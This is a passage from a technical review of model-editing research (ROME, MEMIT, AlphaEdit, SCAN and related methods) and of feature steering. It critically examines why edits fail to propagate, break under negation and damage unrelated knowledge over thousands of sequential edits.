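Here *q*₁ and *a*₁ are the question and answer for the edited fact, and *q*₂ and *a*₂ are those for a related one.

A model with only two weights could have a gradient of (3, 4) for "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States" and (4, 3) for "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks English". Their GradSim would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. An edit that changes the weights by −0.001 × (3, 4) would lower the probability of *United States* by about 2.5 percentage points and the probability of *English* by about 2.4. If the second gradient were (4, −3), GradSim would be 0 and the probability of *English* would hardly change. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the two facts are logically connected, and it doesn't show what will replace *English*.

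Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT and compared GradSim with how far each edit spread to the facts that should have changed. The correlation was as high as 0.85. But the data points fell into two clusters, which the researchers think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between two clusters can produce much of a correlation alone. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that similar gradients cause an edit to spread.

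The measure does help to explain three odd failures, which appear when an edit makes DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- **Negation.** The model also completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with *Syria*. The gradients of a fact and its negation are very similar.
- **Over-spreading.** When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the model may answer *Syria* instead of *Arabic*. The edited fact's gradient is closer to that of the wrong answer than to that of the right one.
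- **Other languages.** In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, an edit made in one language usually fails in the other. The gradients have a similarity near zero.

Qin and colleagues conclude that such failures are associated with low gradient similarity (GradSim). That fits the failure of edits to transfer between languages. With negation, however, the similarity is high, and the edit spreads to the negated sentence, where it makes the answer wrong.

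### "Is" and "is not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested negation on a much larger scale in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, applying nine methods from the same family as ROME to 2,000 facts from each of four datasets. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model then completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with *English*, as intended, but it did the same for "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

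They also turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages among the nine methods for Llama-3-8B. A good edit would score high in the first and last columns of figures and low in the middle one.

| Dataset | New answer to the edited prompt | New answer to the negated prompt | Judged the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|
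| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 46–77 |
| ZsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 60–71 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 16–34 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78 | 4–8 | 46–66 |

On Wiki-CounterFact, negation caused few errors, and two methods did about as well on the dataset's true-or-false questions as on the edited prompts, although Liu and colleagues write that every method collapses on every dataset. Edits also succeeded less often on Wiki-CounterFact. The researchers see this as a trade-off, in which the harder a method pushes towards the new answer, the less the rest of the sentence matters.

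Qin and colleagues don't report how unedited models complete negated prompts. Some of the failure may therefore come from a general weakness with negation, especially as they found such similar gradients for a fact and its negation. But another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. They edited Llama with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then asked what her mother language is. On Multi-CounterFact, the model gave the answer that the edit had negated between 76 and 86 per cent of the time.

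Liu and colleagues suggest that the edits create a shortcut from the last token of the subject, *Darrieux*, to the target word, *English*, that largely bypasses the words between them. They compare this to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a little meaningless noise changes the classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

Such a shortcut is likely because of how these methods work. ROME and its relatives act at the last token of the subject, and in these models a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Since *not* comes after *Darrieux*, the edited block writes the same vector whether or not the sentence contains *not*. Only later computation can take the negation into account, and it has to counteract a strong bias towards *English*. A true-or-false question exposes the shortcut because the right answer is *True*, which a link from *Darrieux*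 to *English* does not make more likely.

### When containment blocks propagation

Földiák's comparison of codes already suggested this conflict. If a model stores Mara's employer and her office city separately, an edit that changes only her employer leaves her office in Leeds. If the model instead recalls her employer and then looks up that company's city, its answer will change to *York*, provided the lookup uses the employer that the edit wrote.

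GradSim measures how much the gradients of two answers overlap, so it is 0 when the answers depend on entirely separate weights. Editing a fact that has its own weights can neither damage nor correct any other fact. When a model stores a fact's consequences separately, better localisation therefore makes propagation worse.

Peter Hase, who led the earlier comparison of tracing and editing, also led an experiment that comes close to this situation. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on statements about an invented world, in which a person's place of education makes some occupations more likely than others. They then edited facts such as where someone had studied and compared the model's answers with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which updates every probability in proportion to the evidence.

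A separate analysis covered edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a second question, such as the person's occupation. The model gave the edited fact correctly every time (efficacy), and its accuracy on the same kind of fact about other people fell only from 91 to 90 per cent (locality). But it answered the second question about the edited person correctly only 1 per cent of the time (propagation). The model had only 83 million parameters, and the consequences were probable rather than certain, so a larger model might do better.

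Separate storage can't explain every failure, because it would leave the old answer in place. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after ROME edits, and the old answer survived in only 20.5 per cent of them. The edits changed most of the answers without correcting them. In 45 per cent of cases the model avoided answering, with phrases such as "a mystery", and in the rest it gave a wrong or unrelated answer.

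The subject's popularity may also matter. ROME's score for logical generalization in GPT-J was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because they have more related facts. The training text may also state many of those facts outright, so that the model memorises them instead of inferring them.

### Consequences that pass through a shared entity

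There is good evidence that models sometimes work out such answers in steps. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". They replaced the internal representation of the linking entity, France, with that of China and checked whether the answer became the renminbi. Such replacements succeeded 85 per cent of the time in Llama-3-8B and 97 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

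This offers a way around the conflict between containment and propagation, because a handle that is selective for an entity can help an edit propagate even where a handle that is selective for one fact blocks it. If a model uses one representation of Calder Rail in every question about the company, a single edit that replaces the representation of Mara's employer with this one should change the model's answers about her office city, chief executive and pension scheme.

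The position of the edited fact in the chain then matters. If the edit changes Mara's employer, "In which city is Mara's employer based?" is an onward question, because the answer is a fact about the new employer. If Mara is also the captain of the chess club, "Who employs the captain of the chess club?" is a lead-in question, because the model has to identify her before it can use the edit. The answer to a lead-in question is the name that the edit inserted, so a model can get it right by producing that name too readily. Shi (2026) points out in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that 241 of 300 two-step MQuAKE cases in one test set end in the inserted name. A high overall score may therefore be weak evidence that a model answers onward questions correctly.

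He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to write each new fact into GPT-J, either at layer 5 alone or at six layers between 5 and 20. Using six layers raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent, but the average is misleading because the whole gain came from lead-in questions. Accuracy on those rose from 3.9 to 39.8 per cent, while accuracy on onward questions fell from 28.3 to 23.3 per cent. The score on a separate test of whether similar subjects keep their old answers fell from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent.

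He and colleagues explain the gain partly by timing. A model may identify the captain only in its middle layers, too late for an edit at layer 5 to apply, but a copy of the edit in a later layer can still work. This is probably part of the reason, but the six copies also lowered the model's score on the unedited first step of lead-in questions from 74.9 to 50.1 per cent, as one would expect if the new name were appearing where it didn't belong.

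Shi tested onward questions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the unedited models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, they got 51 to 54 per cent of the original versions right. The table shows this ability after four kinds of edit, alongside how many facts of the same kind about other subjects the models still knew. The figures are percentages, and the ranges cover the three models.

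| Method | Onward questions answered | Similar facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 26–42 |
| CaKE | 27–34 | 25–39 |
| AlphaEdit | 46–53 | 93–99 |
| LEGIBLE | 62–71 | 46–66 |

Yao and colleagues developed CaKE, which trains a model on practice questions that require the new fact. In their own tests on the MQuAKE benchmark, CaKE scored 57.3 per cent, compared with 17.6 per cent for ROME. According to Shi, CaKE's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes entirely from questions whose answers already appear in its training text.

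AlphaEdit, the descendant of ROME designed to preserve other knowledge, kept by far the most facts and still beat fine-tuning on questions about an edit's consequences. Containing an edit therefore does not always hurt its propagation. But when the question described the edited subject instead of naming it, AlphaEdit succeeded only 2 to 12 per cent of the time. Its edit responds to the subject's name in early layers, so it would usually work when a question uses "Mara Lindqvist" and usually fail when it uses "the captain of the chess club".

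Fine-tuning fails in a different way. A model fine-tuned to make someone a citizen of Japan will say *Japan* when asked her citizenship, but it may still name the old country's head of state as hers. Shi looked at the model's internal state at the end of phrases such as "the country she is a citizen of". In Qwen2.5-7B, this state was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38 per cent of questions, up from 23 per cent before the edit. Replacing it with the state the original model has when it reads *Japan* raised accuracy to about 55 per cent, from between 21 and 28 per cent depending on the method, though the question format was slightly different. The model could still do the second step, such as getting from a country to its head of state, but the edit had not given it the right country to start from.

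LEGIBLE, Shi's own method, trains the model to produce that state. One part of the training moves the phrase's representation towards the original model's representation of the new entity, and another keeps the same phrase's representation unchanged for a few other subjects. LEGIBLE has the best results so far on onward questions, with the score rising to 78 per cent in a 14-billion-parameter model, but it left far fewer similar facts intact than AlphaEdit did. It also trains small additions to the weights in every layer and targets a pattern across the whole residual stream, which is very different from editing a selective unit.

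Another approach is to edit the consequences as well. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits the facts along a chain together while protecting neighbouring facts. On MQuAKE, it achieved relative gains over the best earlier method of 6.3 per cent on two-step questions and 15.8 per cent on four-step ones, though the score only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. Someone has to specify which facts to change and which to protect.

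### Which consequences should follow?

It isn't always possible to list the consequences of an edit. Hase and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophy of belief revision, where someone learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The new fact doesn't determine which, so there is no correct answer to check the model's statement of Obama's nationality against. The problem also arises with ordinary edits, since learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't tell us the new address. For stranger edits, such as making the moon out of cheese, nobody could list the consequences.

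Even RippleEdits has this difficulty. Cohen and colleagues expect Prince's mother to stay the same when an edit makes Carminowe his sibling, but one of their rules infers a person's mother from a sibling's mother. Depending on whom it is applied to, the rule would change Prince's mother to Carminowe's or Carminowe's to Prince's. Neither change is necessary if they are half-brothers. Edits can also conflict with one another. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) uses a version of MQuAKE that omits the cases where another edit in the benchmark made the expected answer wrong.

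Most editing methods receive only a prompt and a new answer, with no source or explanation. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of missing context, and it affects even the edit that changes Mara's employer to *Calder Rail*. If she changed jobs, the model should still say that she once worked with Tom Okafor at Northgate Bank. If the old record was a mistake, she may never have met him. The prompt and the new answer are the same in both cases.

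## Why do edits damage unrelated knowledge?

Editing a model to change Mara Lindqvist's employer may also change its answer about her former colleague Tom Okafor, who still works at Northgate Bank, because ROME and similar methods change a matrix that the model applies to every token. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) worked out how much such an edit changes everything else the matrix stores.

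### How one edit moves another fact

A ROME edit adds Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ to the matrix *W*, where *k*ₑ is the edited fact's key, the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's name. If *k*ⱼ is the key of some other fact, the new matrix returns the old output for it plus

shift = *p*(*k*ₑ, *k*ⱼ) × **δ**, where *p*(*k*ₑ, *k*ⱼ) = (*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ*k*ⱼ / (*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ*k*ₑ

Here **δ** is the change the editor wanted in the output for the edited fact, and *p* is the overlap between the two keys. The edited fact's key has an overlap of 1 with itself, so its output changes by the full **δ**. If another fact's key has an overlap of 0.02 with it, that fact's output changes by 2 per cent of **δ**, whether or not the fact is related to the edit.

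In the earlier two-neuron block, Mara's key was (2, 1). If *C* weights the neurons equally and Tom's key is (1, 1), the overlap between the two keys is (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 1 × 1), or 0.6, so 60 per cent of the change meant for Mara also reaches Tom. A key of (1, −2), which is possible with gated neurons, would have no overlap with Mara's.

The *C*⁻¹ in the formula means that keys are compared after "whitening", which stretches and rotates the space of keys until, over ordinary text, every direction carries the same amount of activity and no two directions vary together. Two raw keys can look alike just because they share patterns common in ordinary text, much as two shoppers who both buy milk may have little else in common. Whitening plays down these common patterns, so the comparison depends more on the distinctive ones.

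If all the whitened keys were at right angles to each other, every overlap would be zero, and an edit of any size would leave the block's output for every other fact unchanged. But a block with 14,336 neurons, as in Llama-3.1-8B, can have at most 14,336 keys at right angles, and the model stores facts about far more people and things than that. Some keys must therefore overlap, as the five features did in the two-dimensional pentagon.

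### From one edit to thousands

After *n* edits, the shifts add up:

total shift = *p*(*k*₁, *k*ⱼ)**δ**₁ + *p*(*k*₂, *k*ⱼ)**δ**₂ + ... + *p*(*k*ₙ, *k*ⱼ)**δ**ₙ

Each new edit also disturbs the facts edited earlier in the sequence, and these disturbances add up. The oldest edits accumulate the most disturbance, so they should be lost first.

The total grows faster when the shifts point the same way. The table shows the total for a hypothetical fact that has an overlap of 0.02 with every edit, assuming each edit makes a change of the same size, δ. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Hu and colleagues.

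| Edits | Changes all in one direction | Changes in random directions | Random, apart from a shared tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2δ | 0.2δ | 0.3δ |
| 1,000 | 20δ | 0.6δ | 2.1δ |
| 10,000 | 200δ | 2δ | 20δ |

If all the changes point the same way, 1,000 edits produce a shift of 1,000 × 0.02δ, or 20δ. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the total grows only with the square root of the number of edits, so 1,000 edits produce a shift of √1,000 × 0.02δ, or about 0.6δ. In the last column, each change has a component one-tenth of its size in a direction common to all the edits and is otherwise random. Beyond the first hundred edits, the common component adds more to the total shift than the random parts do.

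Hu and colleagues write that interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends towards infinity, but their formula only allows linear growth and doesn't require it. They found both positive and negative overlaps, centred on zero, so many shifts would cancel even if every edit pushed in the same direction. Random directions are therefore a better guess for a typical fact, unless the edits have something in common. A shift of 20δ would then take a million edits instead of 1,000. The total still has no upper limit, but the difference matters to someone with 5,000 facts to correct.

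The researchers also kept editing GPT-J with ROME until it forgot a set of unrelated facts, and its confidence in those facts fell progressively. This shows that damage accumulates, but not that the shift grows linearly or that the facts with the largest overlaps suffered most.

### Overlaps in real models

Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps between the keys of 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. The overlaps peaked sharply at zero and had heavy tails, so most pairs of keys were nearly at right angles while a few were almost the same. In general, larger models in a family had a sharper peak, and later layers had more overlap than early ones.

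They measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails, and treated a higher value as a sign of weaker overlap. That isn't quite right, because halving every overlap would leave the kurtosis unchanged. Their lists of the most similar pairs of facts are easier to interpret. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the 20 highest overlaps fall gradually from 1.00 to 0.61. In the first layer of GPT-J, a much larger model, seven pairs have an overlap of 1.00 and the next highest is 0.13, so the larger model separates most facts far better but doesn't separate those seven pairs at all.

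One such pair is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. According to the formula, an edit in that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. A single edit with an overlap of 1 moves the other fact by a full δ. That is further than 1,000 edits in random directions, each with an overlap of 0.02, would move it combined. The heavy tails may therefore matter more than the average overlap.

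Spelling is a simpler explanation for these pairs than Hu and colleagues' view that the facts are closely related, which fits poorly with another of the pairs, Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. In all seven pairs the names end in the same letters or digits, and the researchers took each key at the last token of the name. GPT-J's first MLP block receives no information from earlier tokens, so two names with the same last token give it the same input. (Some entity cells had a similar weakness, such as the one shared by Japan and the Empire of Japan.) ROME normally edits a later layer, where the vector for a name contains more of its context, so these pairs probably exaggerate the risk.

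The paper calls superposition the fundamental reason that long sequences of edits fail. Its algebra supports only the narrower claim that an edit to one matrix can't change another fact's output unless the two facts' keys overlap. Keys can overlap even when the model has enough dimensions to keep them separate. For example, Mara and Tom worked at the same bank, so their keys may share a direction for banking, and sharing it helps the model generalise. The researchers also didn't vary the overlap to see whether the damage changed.

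### Collapse under sequential editing

Results from MEMIT, ROME's successor, show that overlap can't be the only cause. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts from the ZsRE dataset into GPT-J in a single batch, with a success rate of 96.7 per cent. ROME, which made the same edits one at a time, had a success rate of 21.0 per cent. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used MEMIT to make 10,000 ZsRE edits to GPT-J, but they did so in 100 rounds of 100, and the success rate was 0.1 per cent.

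Both experiments used the same method, model, dataset and number of edits, so the keys must have overlapped about as much in each. When MEMIT makes the edits in a single batch, it solves for them together and can allow for the overlaps between new facts, but when it makes them in separate rounds, a later edit can undo part of an earlier one.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes how an edited model slowly loses earlier edits and other facts, and then fails abruptly. With MEMIT, the abrupt failure began after about 1,400 edits, although GPT-2 XL had lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before that. The edit that finally broke a model did not break it when the researchers made it first, so the earlier edits must have left the model vulnerable.

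The edited matrices also grow. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that the norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size, rose with every edit. In Llama-3-8B it grew more than tenfold under MEMIT and about twofold under AlphaEdit. In one layer of GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues recorded an increase from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that activations after the edited layers move to a different region of activation space. Once early layers change, later layers receive inputs unlike those in training, and their keys change too. The interference formula does not account for this because it assumes that *k*ⱼ stays fixed.

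Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation of collapse, which is that edits disrupt the strongest mappings within the model's matrices. Any matrix is a sum of such mappings, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength. When the researchers rebuilt the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B from only the strongest mappings, which made up 5 per cent of the total strength, the model kept about 63 per cent of its score on a set of language tests. Random changes to the strongest mappings did far more harm than equally large changes to the weakest. Over 2,000 MEMIT edits, the directions of the strongest mappings gradually turned until they were almost at right angles to the original ones, and the model's performance collapsed over the same period.

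The proposed remedy, REVIVE, removes from each update any part that reads from or writes to the strongest directions. The table shows results, in percentages, for Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits made in rounds of 100.

| Method | CounterFact: new answer preferred on rewordings | CounterFact: similar facts kept | ZsRE: new answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 9.4 | 89.7 | 35.7 |
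| MEMIT | 55.0 | 48.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6 | 62.2 | 83.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9 | 52.3 | 90.6 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1 | 60.2 | 93.4 |

CounterFact only checks which of two answers is more probable, so a model that has stopped working scores around 50 per cent. The same model scores close to zero on ZsRE, which checks the answer itself.

REVIVE largely prevents collapse. On average, the protected models kept 86 per cent of their performance on the language tests, while MEMIT alone reduced it almost to zero after 3,000 edits. But the score for similar facts still fell from 89.7 to about 60 per cent. An edited model can therefore write and reason normally but now give wrong answers about many of Mara's former colleagues.

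### AlphaEdit: avoiding the protected keys

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to make the overlap with protected facts zero. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions in which these keys have almost no component. They project each update onto those directions before adding it to the matrix. They also include a term that penalises changes to earlier edits. In theory, the block's output for every protected fact stays the same.

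In the two-neuron block, AlphaEdit would keep a protected fact from moving but shift an unprotected one more than ROME does. Suppose that the only protected key is (1, 0). Mara's key is (2, 1), so an ordinary ROME edit adds 0.4**δ** to the first neuron's written vector and shifts the protected fact by the same amount. AlphaEdit would leave the first neuron unchanged and, ignoring the term that keeps updates small, add all of **δ** to the second neuron's written vector. The protected fact would no longer move, but the shift at Tom's unprotected key, (1, 1), would rise from 0.6**δ** to 1.0**δ**.

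The guarantee is also approximate. A hundred thousand keys will normally have some activity along every direction in a 14,336-dimensional space, which would leave no direction free for an edit. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if the protected keys' activity along it falls below a small cut-off.

After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 per cent on the original CounterFact prompts and 94.2 per cent on rewordings, while MEMIT scored about 65 per cent on both. With AlphaEdit, the model's general abilities held up through 3,000 edits, the largest number tested. Yet the score for facts similar to the edited ones fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent, despite AlphaEdit's proof that protected knowledge doesn't change.

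Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. By then Llama-3-8B had dropped from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, and from about 0.6 to 0.1 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. After about 5,000 edits it also became worse at telling which requests to refuse. The three standard editing scores don't measure any of these abilities.

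Suresh and Hariharan's CounterFact results are harder to interpret. At 5,000 edits, all four models scored 48 or 49 per cent, no better than chance, but at 10,000 edits GPT-J scored 97.8 per cent. A collapsed model is unlikely to recover through thousands of further edits, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. Their GPT-J scores at 10,000 edits roughly match those of Zhang and colleagues (89.7 and 86.8 per cent on rewordings), so for this model the low score at 5,000 edits is more doubtful than the high one at 10,000.

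They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though their scores on edits, rewordings and similar facts matched the original paper's. Correcting a fault in the text-generation code appeared to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones. Another bug may remain, but good scores on the probability of single answers clearly don't show that a model still writes properly.

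CounterFact's scoring is also lenient. Liu and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's first choice in their tests of SCAN, and by that standard AlphaEdit succeeded on only 39.6 per cent of rewordings after 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B.

### Removing what the edits have in common

The number of edits AlphaEdit can make before it fails also depends on the model and the facts. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made about 20,000 edits with each of several methods. With AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 86.1 per cent on the ZsRE dataset but 6.4 per cent on FEVER. Mistral-7B scored zero on all four datasets.

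The paper's own method, StableEdit, kept working through many more edits. For each edit, it calculates how the block's output would have to change, subtracts a running average over all the edits so far, and rescales the result. The subtraction removes the component that the edits have in common, which grows fastest in the earlier example. Successive weight updates are then nearly at right angles to each other. After 500,000 edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 24.9 per cent before editing.

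The overlaps between Llama's facts presumably depend little on the editing method, so this is good evidence that a long sequence of edits need not destroy a model with overlapping keys. Earlier edits even made later ones more successful by improving the method's estimate of the average.

The evidence that the normalisation itself prevents damage is weaker. Ma and colleagues report a "dramatic collapse" when they remove it from StableEdit. But without it, Mistral-7B scored 39.1 per cent on edited facts and 41.6 per cent on unrelated facts, the same as the unedited model. The edits had failed to take effect, so this test can't show whether the normalisation prevents damage.

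StableEdit's scores for unrelated facts also show a problem with the benchmarks. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct the score rose from 38.9 to 53.8 per cent over the 500,000 edits. The model therefore now answers many supposedly unrelated questions differently, even though a higher score looks like an improvement. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* that accuracy also doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another, so they check whether the model gives the same answer as before.

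### SCAN: editing through sparse features

SCAN avoids accumulated changes to the weights by leaving the model's own weights alone. It relies on a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces what an MLP block does using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Liu and colleagues make an edit in three steps:

1. They estimate how much each active feature contributes to the old answer, directly or through other features, and discard those that contribute little.
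2. From the rest, they select features that are active at the last token of the subject's name, and train new written vectors for them until the model gives the new answer.
3. They store the new vectors with a list of the features. When a later prompt activates a similar set of features, SCAN adds the difference between the new and old vectors to the residual stream.

In the terms used here, this is steering that a stored condition switches on. Two sets of features are "similar" if the features they share make up more than a quarter of the distinct features across both sets. Two sets of 100 features would need to share more than 40, since sharing 40 would leave 160 distinct features, and 40 / 160 is exactly 0.25. Mara's edit would thus depend on a pattern of many features, none of which would have to be selective for her.

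Whether an edit is triggered by the right prompts depends heavily on which features are compared. When the researchers compared all the important features in Qwen3-8B, rewordings of an edited fact had an average similarity of 0.26 to the original prompt, while prompts about different people had 0.30. Prompts about two people's native languages share features for languages in general, which a rewording may not activate. Using only features active at the end of the subject's name raised the similarity of rewordings to 0.59 and lowered that of prompts about other people to 0.16. At the quarter threshold, 99 per cent of the rewordings would have triggered the edit, but so would 7 per cent of the prompts about other people.

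After 1,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, SCAN scored 100 per cent on the original CounterFact prompts, 98.3 per cent on rewordings and 93.0 per cent on locality. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 100, 86.7 and 95.1 per cent. Its performance on six general benchmarks held up through 3,000 edits with SCAN, but had fallen close to zero by 2,000 with two older methods. Much of this stability comes from SCAN's design, because an edit takes effect only when the input closely resembles a stored fact, and a mathematics problem will rarely resemble a fact about a person that closely.

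Liu and colleagues report no editing scores for more than 1,000 edits. If SCAN compares each prompt with every stored edit, false matches should become more common as the store grows. For example, if an unrelated prompt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any particular edit, it would match at least one of 1,000 edits about 10 per cent of the time, and at least one of 10,000 about 63 per cent of the time. The three scores also don't cover propagation or the negated questions that other methods failed on. A question that describes an edit's subject without naming it might not activate enough of the stored features to trigger the edit.

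GRACE, an older method that stores corrections for particular internal states, applies them under too narrow a condition. On the same CounterFact test with Qwen3-8B, it scored 100 per cent on the original prompts and almost 100 per cent on locality, but only 0.65 per cent on rewordings. It left other facts alone because its edits hardly ever applied to anything except the exact prompt.

### Few weights, many behaviours

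MEMIT and AlphaEdit change one matrix in each of five layers of Llama-3-8B, which is less than 4 per cent of the model's weights, but thousands of sequential edits to those matrices can ruin abilities that none of the edits concerned. Wan and colleagues made up to 10,000 edits by adding just one neuron to a model and using a separate network to generate new weights for it for each question about an edited fact. Changing a few parameters can therefore change many behaviours. To predict how far an edit will spread, an editor needs to know which inputs activate the changed part and how strongly, which can't be worked out from the number of weights or neurons changed.

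## Can behaviour be steered through single features or neurons?

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so it avoids the damage that builds up over thousands of edits, but it still needs something inside the model to adjust. The best-known example is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet (2024), which responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports that when they turned this feature up, the model talked about the bridge.

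### How a sparse autoencoder produces a feature

The Golden Gate feature is a direction in the residual stream, and the researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE computes an activation *z* for every feature in its dictionary and then rebuilds the model's vector **h** from the active ones:

*z*ⱼ = ReLU(**e**ⱼ · **h** + *b*ⱼ)

**ĥ** = *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + ... + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

Each feature reads with one vector, **e**, and writes with another, **d**, much as a neuron does. Training adjusts both to make this sum as small as possible:

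‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + ... + *z*ₘ)

The squared term is the error in the rebuilt vector, and the rest is a penalty on feature activations. Suppose λ is 1, and the SAE can rebuild a vector perfectly using ten features with an activation of 1 each, or with a squared error of 2 using one feature with an activation of 4. The perfect version has a loss of 10 and the rough one has a loss of 6, so training favours the rough one. The penalty therefore keeps the number of active features small, but it also means the rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original.

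Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train SAEs with this objective and make **e** and **d** the same vector. In many other SAEs the two vectors differ, so a feature can add something to the model other than what activates it.

Clamping a feature means holding its activation at a chosen value *c*, which adds (*c* − *z*)**d** to the residual stream. If the bridge feature has an activation of 8 in a guide to San Francisco and 0 in a recipe, clamping it to 5 adds 5**d** to the recipe but subtracts 3**d** from the guide. Clamping it far above its normal range adds a positive multiple of **d** to both. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) avoided the change of sign by adding the same amount of **d** in every context.

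Either way, the researcher overrides the feature's response to the text. The bridge feature normally activates when a bridge comes up, but clamping it high keeps the bridge direction in the model's residual stream even while the model writes about soup. The feature's selectivity helped the researchers find and name it, but does not determine where the steering applies.

### Anthropic's test on social biases

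In October 2024, Anthropic ran a more demanding test of steering than getting a model to talk about a bridge. The researchers picked 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, and steered with each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with two question-answering tests, and bias with questions about abortion, immigration and nine kinds of social bias.

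Steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to general ability. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The safe range was roughly the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

Within the band, many features had the effects their labels suggested. The table shows how the share of anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers changed, in percentage points, as the researchers turned up three of the features.

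| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality and independence | +18 | +24 |

The anti-abortion feature did not appear to activate in text about immigration, yet it moved answers about immigration by 21.6 points, compared with 3.9 points for the immigration feature. Turning up a feature for "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent, though its label might have led someone to expect a reduction. It also raised the age bias score by 13 per cent, so its effect was not limited to gender bias.

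With 29 features and 11 kinds of bias, there are 319 combinations, and Anthropic estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question. Chance should produce a few odd results, but a shift of more than 20 points is hard to explain by chance. Anthropic suggests that the concepts behind the features may be correlated. That seems likely, since people who oppose abortion and people who oppose immigration overlap in many countries, and a model trained on their writing could easily learn a direction that functions as "conservative" in later layers.

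Turning up a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the age bias score by 17 per cent and the disability bias score by 7 per cent without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. But in a smaller comparison, instructions in the prompt had on-target and off-target effects comparable to those of the features, and prompting doesn't require training an SAE on the model's activations.

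### Simple baselines and better-chosen features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on a larger scale. It scored methods on whether they made Gemma-2 models include a given concept in their answers while still following the user's instruction and writing fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, fine-tuning came next, and SAE features were not competitive.

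One of the simple alternatives to an SAE is a difference of means. A researcher records the model's activations on text with the concept and on text without it, averages each set, and steers with the difference. Written out in terms of an SAE's features, this vector is

**v** = Δ₁**d**₁ + Δ₂**d**₂ + ... + Δₘ**d**ₘ + (what the SAE misses)

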